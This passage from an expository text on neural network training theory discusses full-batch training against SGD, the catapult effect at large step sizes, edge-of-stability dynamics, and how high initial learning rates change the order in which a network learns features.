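These runs still contained randomness from the crops and flips. Without any altered images, the full-batch method reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its original learning rate and 90.07% with twice that rate. Geiping and colleagues then made ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. On this dataset, full-batch training reached 95.11% in a single run and SGD averaged 95.20%. The only randomness in the full-batch run came from the starting weights and the choice of copies.

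One objection is that the penalty replaces the noise, so the experiment confirms that the effect of the noise matters. Geiping and colleagues accept that the penalty imitates a bias of SGD, but they reply that adding it to SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, so it is not simply a strong regulariser that would improve any training method. The objection is partly fair, but the penalty and the higher learning rate together account for less than two percentage points of accuracy, and a deterministic method can obtain that gain. The deterministic method needs much more computation, and Geiping and colleagues still recommend SGD for practical use.

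### Large steps without noise

Deterministic training can also leave the linearised regime by itself if its steps are large. Lewkowycz and colleagues showed that a real network can still converge at step sizes above 2/λmax, the limit derived earlier for a constant kernel with largest eigenvalue λmax. Their simplest example has one training input, x = 1, with label 0, and a linear network of width m with output f = (u · v)/√m. For this network, λmax = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, and each step of gradient descent gives exactly

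f → (1 − ηλmax + η²f²/m) f

λmax → λmax + (ηf²/m)(ηλmax − 4)

At infinite width, the terms divided by m vanish and the kernel stays constant. At finite width, a step size between 2/λmax and 4/λmax first makes the output grow. Once f² is comparable to m, λmax falls substantially under the second equation until training is stable again. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the "catapult effect".

For example, let m = 1,000, λmax = 2 and f = 1 at the start, so the critical step size is 1. At a step size of 1.5, the linearised model's output would double in size at every step. In the real network, the loss rises from 0.5 to about 185 in five steps and then falls towards zero, while λmax drops from 2 to about 0.12. The rise takes a number of steps proportional to log m, so it is short even in very wide networks. Training diverges at step sizes above 4/λmax.

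*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives the same critical value, 2/λmax, as the step size above which wide networks stop matching linear models. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that ReLU networks could still be trained at step sizes up to about 12/λmax. In a full-batch experiment on 512 MNIST images, a two-layer ReLU network predicted best at step sizes above the critical value and close to this maximum. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) also reports that linear classification networks trained without SGD predicted best in the catapult range.

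Large steps do not always improve predictions. For one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, small step sizes did as well as large ones when Lewkowycz and colleagues gave each run the same total training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). The departure from linear training can also be temporary. In the MNIST experiment, a linear model built after ten steps matched the network's accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/λmax. The network had returned to nearly linear training, but with a different kernel.

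### The edge of stability

The catapult effect begins when the step size is too large for the starting kernel. A network can also reach the stability limit later, because its curvature tends to rise during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In full-batch training, the sharpness usually rose to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods.

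In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they reduced the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. The step size therefore seems to limit the sharpness.

With squared loss, the sharpness of a linearised network would not change during training. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 by approximating gradient flow, which has neither noise nor large steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size η under 0.0009 to keep the sharpness below 2/η throughout. The sharpness rose less in wider networks, as NTK theory predicts.

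Cohen and colleagues do not claim that lower sharpness leads to better predictions, and they could not explain why the sharpness rises. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues later proved for a simple function why training ends with sharpness just below 2/η. Work on a general theory continues, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

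### High initial learning rates

Learning rate and noise are hard to separate in ordinary SGD because a higher rate also amplifies the noise. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) studied the common practice of starting training with a high rate and lowering it later. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, an initial rate of 0.01 gave better accuracy than 0.1 for the first 60 epochs. The network that started at 0.1 overtook the other once they lowered its rate.

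Their explanation is that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns. They constructed a dataset with two kinds of pattern. A linear classifier can fit the first kind, but the pattern is noisy, so learning it accurately takes many examples. The second kind is not linear, but a network can memorise it from a few examples. Of 10,000 training examples, 2,000 would contain only the first kind, 2,000 only the second and 6,000 both.

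With a low learning rate, the network memorises the memorable pattern first. The 6,000 examples with both patterns then have little error left, so the network learns the noisy pattern from only 2,000 examples. With a high learning rate, the training noise prevents this memorisation, and the network learns the noisy pattern from all 8,000 examples that contain it. It learns the memorable pattern after the rate falls.

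Li and colleagues tested this by adding a small, easily memorised patch to CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained at a low learning rate relied on the patch early, which reduced their accuracy on images without it, while those trained at a high rate did not use it until the rate fell.

This is evidence that noise can help, but the proof depends on feature learning. The tangent kernel changes during training, and the noise limits which kernels the network can learn. Li and colleagues remark that the order of learning would not affect the final result in a strongly convex problem, because such a problem has only one minimum. The proof uses Gaussian noise and a penalty on large weights, so constant Gaussian noise can help in some settings, even though it fails in *Shape Matters*.

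### Four combinations of noise and regime

Deterministic training need not be linearised, and linearised training need not be deterministic. Researchers have studied all four combinations.

| | Linearised regime | Feature-learning regime |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic steps | Full-batch training of a wide network below the critical step size (Lewkowycz and colleagues) | Full-batch training of a VGG network with rising sharpness (Cohen and colleagues) |
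| Random steps | Langevin dynamics with a large output multiplier (Oberweis and Cayci) | SGD with label noise in a two-layer linear network (*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*) |

Comparing noiseless training in the linearised regime with label-noise SGD in the feature-learning regime changes both the noise and the regime. The better solution reached with label noise in *Shape Matters* is therefore not evidence that noise would help a network that stays linearised.
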